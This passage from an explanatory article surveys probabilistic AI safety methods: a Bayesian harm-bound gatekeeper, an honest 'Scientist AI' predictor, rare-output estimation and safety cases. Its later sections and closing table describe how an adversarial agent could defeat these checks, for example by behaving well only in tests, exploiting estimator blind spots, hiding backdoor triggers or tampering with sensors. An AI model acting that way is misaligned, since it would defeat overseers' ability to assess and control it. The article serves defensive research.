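The weighted average is about 0.8%, so a gatekeeper that compared the average with a 1% limit would approve the plan. The more cautious rule ranks the theories from highest weight to lowest and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those above it. With α at 0.005, it keeps all three theories and blocks the plan because of the 60% risk. With α at 0.05, it drops the missing-roof theory but still blocks the plan because of the 2% risk. With α at 0.2, it keeps only the sound-roof theory and approves the plan.

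Let w be the weight that the true theory had before any observations, and let δ be an acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. If α is less than δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every action,

P(harm according to the true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm) according to any theory kept.

If the three theories started with equal weights, setting α to 0.005 gives a guarantee that holds with probability at least 98%. The proof has three steps:

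1. After each observation, the gatekeeper multiplies the true theory's weight by q/m. Here q is the probability that the true theory gave to the observation, and m is the weighted average of the probabilities that all the theories gave. One divided by the weight is therefore multiplied by m/q. Since observations really do occur with probability q, the average of m/q is at most 1, so this number is never expected to rise.
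2. A positive number that is never expected to rise has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. Otherwise, somebody could profit on average by betting on it.
3. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δw, which is more than α. The combined weight of the theories is at most 1, so the rule always keeps the true one. The most worried theory it keeps predicts at least as much harm as the true theory does.

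This version of the bound allows observations to depend on one another and on the agent's earlier actions. Another version requires independent observations from a fixed source. That second version uses only the theory with the highest product of weight and predicted harm, but it holds only after "enough" data, and Bengio and colleagues don't calculate how much that is.

Both versions assume that the true theory is on the list from the start, which is a strong assumption about the real world. If the tank's drain can run backwards and no theory allows for it, the bound does not cover that danger. Long lists also make the rule very cautious. If the true theory is one of a million that start with equal weights, α must be below 0.00000001 for 99% reliability, so a theory with almost no support can block an action.

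The approach can still help against tampering. Suppose that a flood is harmful under one theory, but only a *recorded* flood is harmful under another. The two theories fit the evidence equally well until somebody interferes with the sensor. If α is small enough, the rule very probably keeps both until then. If tampering is also harmful under the correct theory, the gatekeeper can block the first attempt.

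### A slot machine that explodes

To test the rules, Bengio and colleagues simulated a slot machine with 10 levers. An unknown list of 10 zeros and ones determined the average reward from each lever, which gave 1,024 possible theories of the machine. The machine exploded if a single reward exceeded a threshold, so seeking high rewards conflicted with staying safe. Each game lasted up to 25 turns, and they ran 10,000 games for each setting.

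When α was close to 0, the rule blocked almost everything, so explosions were rare and rewards were low. When α was close to 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like the weighted average, and sometimes gave both lower rewards and more explosions.

The theorem guarantees nothing in this game unless α is below 1/1,024, so it doesn't cover the settings at which the agent earned a lot. At large values of α, the rule usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true chance of causing an explosion was 50%. The experiment also shows the danger of limiting only the risk of each individual action. Even a gatekeeper given the true theory had many explosions when it allowed a 10% risk per turn, because 25 turns at that risk carry a 93% chance of an explosion.

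Calculating the weights exactly is impractical for realistic problems, so Bengio and colleagues would train a neural network to estimate them. They list the effect of the network's errors as an open problem, including the possibility that the agent learns to find loopholes in the estimates.

### From the guardrail to an honest predictor

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) develops the idea into a "Scientist AI", which estimates the probability that another AI's proposed action will cause harm and rejects the action if the probability is too high. When the stakes are high, a second copy could check the first. The Scientist AI could also refuse questions that start from an almost impossible premise, because its estimates would be unreliable.

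A predictor like this might become dangerous. If its developers rewarded it whenever its published forecasts came true, it could learn to make them come true, for example by predicting a water shortage that leads people to hoard water. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) therefore propose training it only to explain a fixed set of data, and never rewarding it for what happens after it answers. The data would distinguish "somebody wrote that the tank is full" from "the tank is full", so that the predictor learns about the world instead of imitating people.

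Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of a specified harm too far even with a guardrail. Imagine sorting randomly initialised networks by how badly they do on the training objective. Let R be the largest share of dangerous networks at any level of error, and let C be the most by which training can multiply that share. Then

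P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. The bound holds because, after training, the dangerous share at each level of error is at most C × R, so the average over all levels is too.

The guarantee therefore depends almost entirely on C and R, which nobody has measured. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would need many coordinated underestimates of risk, and that C is modest because training gives no reward for causing harm. These arguments are plausible, but the theorem assumes a limit on C instead of deriving one. Researchers also couldn't easily measure R by sampling, because the networks that matter are those that predict well, and a randomly initialised network almost never does.

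The theorem also measures harm by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the training data, so it gives no protection against a danger that the data don't reveal. It doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, malicious prompts or the safety of agents built around the predictor. Bengio and colleagues have not yet written the program that would sort the data into facts and reports.

### Estimates that presume independence

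The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded, studies *heuristic arguments*. A heuristic argument estimates a quantity by assuming that its parts are unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) traces this "presumption of independence" to a 2022 paper by Christiano and colleagues.

The one-in-a-million estimate for both of the tank's sensors jamming on the same night presumed that they jam independently, so it has to rise once someone points out that frost could jam both. A heuristic estimate is always open to this kind of revision, whereas new arguments from the same premises can't overturn a valid proof. Even so, a good estimator should not make errors it could have predicted. If its estimates for sensors are predictably too low, it should already have raised them.

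Heuristic arguments might succeed where proofs about neural networks become too loose, because a heuristic argument can rest on the assumption that unrelated errors mostly cancel. The compact proofs of Gross and colleagues, by contrast, had to cover the worst case.

### Estimating what almost never happens

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested whether such methods can detect behaviour too rare to appear in ordinary tests. Wu and Hilton gave small language models random inputs of eight types, such as computer code or Spanish words, and chose output tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They found the true probabilities by running each model about 4.3 billion times on each type of input. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs, too few to estimate such small probabilities by counting how often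 the token appeared.

*Importance sampling* makes a rare event more common in simulation, then corrects the estimate for this. To estimate how often both sensors jam, an engineer could simulate nights on which each sensor jams with probability 1/2 instead of 1/1,000. Both would jam on a quarter of them. Each such night is (0.001/0.5)<sup>2</sup> = 0.000004 times as likely in reality as in the simulation, so the estimate is 0.25 × 0.000004, or one in a million. For a language model, the method searches for inputs that make the chosen output more likely.

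*Activation extrapolation* doesn't need an example of the rare event. One version splits the network's internal numbers into two uncorrelated parts, then pairs the first part from each run with the second part from every run. For the tank, an engineer with records of 65,536 nights could pair the first sensor's state on each night with the second sensor's state on every night. That gives 4.3 billion artificial nights, and both sensors would be jammed on about 4,300 of them, or one in a million. If frost sometimes jams both sensors together, the pairing loses this correlation and the estimate is too low.

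Both approaches did better than simple counting, and importance sampling usually did best. But it can fail if nobody can find an input that triggers the behaviour, and hidden triggers are what developers would most want to know about. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* reports that importance sampling often gives an estimate of zero for the rarest outputs, while extrapolation tends to overestimate rare events because uncorrelated parts may still be related. It proposes breaking a rare event into stages. For example, if an output gets a fairly high score in one of every 1,000 runs, and one in 1,000 of those high-scoring runs produces it, its probability is one in a million.

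The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since turned to a more basic goal, outperforming random sampling, which it describes in *Competing with sampling*. The talk *Low probability estimation* explains the conjecture behind this goal, which is that people should be able to estimate anything they can learn from running a network on random inputs at least as well by analysing the network's structure.

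A single ReLU unit shows how this might work. If its input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, calculus gives its average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, without running the unit. The next layer adds up many such outputs. If they are roughly independent, each sum also approximately follows a bell curve, so the calculation can continue.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* applied a refined version to simple networks with four hidden layers of 256 units. It sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It could also estimate, to within 30%, some probabilities 100 times too small for sampling to detect with the same effort. But the program often took longer to run than sampling, because the researchers had not optimised it for their hardware.

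If the method worked for advanced models, developers could train a model to reduce the estimated probability of a disaster that had never occurred in training. But these networks had random weights, and the present method doesn't track the particular connections between units that training creates. According to Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, matching the performance of sampling would be a major breakthrough even for a trained network with only 432 parameters.

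### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides the main claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence, which may include proofs, tests, calculations and inspections. Suppose the water company claims that the chance of a flood is below one in 1,000 per year:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Yearly chance that it is wrong |
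|---|---|---|
| If the model is right, the level never passes 95 | A machine-checked proof | 0.001% |
| The pump runs the program described in the proof | A signed statement from a secure chip | 0.01% |
| The sensor is accurate to within 1 unit | Monthly calibration | 0.03% |
| No water enters except through the pump | Inspection of the roof and pipes | 0.05% |

The figures add up to 0.091%, just below the 0.1% limit. Adding them is valid even if the failures are related, because the probability that at least one claim is wrong cannot exceed the total. Here too, a better proof would hardly lower the total, while better inspections might halve it.

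The 2026 argument by Bengio and colleagues has a similar structure. It combines a theorem with three other claims: that dangerous predictors are rare, that training doesn't reward consequences, and that nobody has slanted the data or the starting assumptions towards harm.

A safety case can still leave out a danger. The company's table doesn't mention a second pump, so the total doesn't include the chance that somebody will install one. Many of the figures are also judgements, and a company that wants approval may choose optimistic ones. Independent reviewers should look for missing claims as well as weak evidence.

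### Could a capable adversary defeat them?

| Approach | What it assumes | What it establishes | How an adversary might defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical tests | Trials are independent and resemble real use | With stated confidence, failures are rarer than a limit | Behave well in tests, or use inputs that the tests missed |
| Bayesian harm bound | The true theory is on the list, and the weights are right | With stated probability, no action is riskier than the worst plausible theory predicts | Find actions whose danger the estimate misses |
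| Heuristic estimate | Quantities are unrelated unless somebody shows otherwise | A best estimate, with no guaranteed margin of error | Hide a connection that the estimator doesn't know about |
| Safety case | The supporting claims are sound and cover every danger | The main claim, as far as the evidence supports it | Exploit a missing danger, or mislead the reviewers |

In principle, the Bayesian bound protects best against an adversary, because it covers every action at once and an agent gains nothing by choosing among them. But this advantage disappears if the estimator is imperfect, because an agent that can consider a million harmful actions may well find some that the estimator misses.

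Even a perfect heuristic estimate can fail to protect people from a backdoor. A random input has a negligible chance of containing the secret trigger, but anyone who knows the trigger can use it at any time.

Millions of realistic trials and a careful safety case might well justify high confidence in a simple pump controller that can't recognise a test. But if an agent can plan around its examiners, developers need evidence that doesn't depend on its cooperation. They could use a proof for the gatekeeper, which the agent has a reason to attack, and measurements for the drain, which can't deceive its testers.
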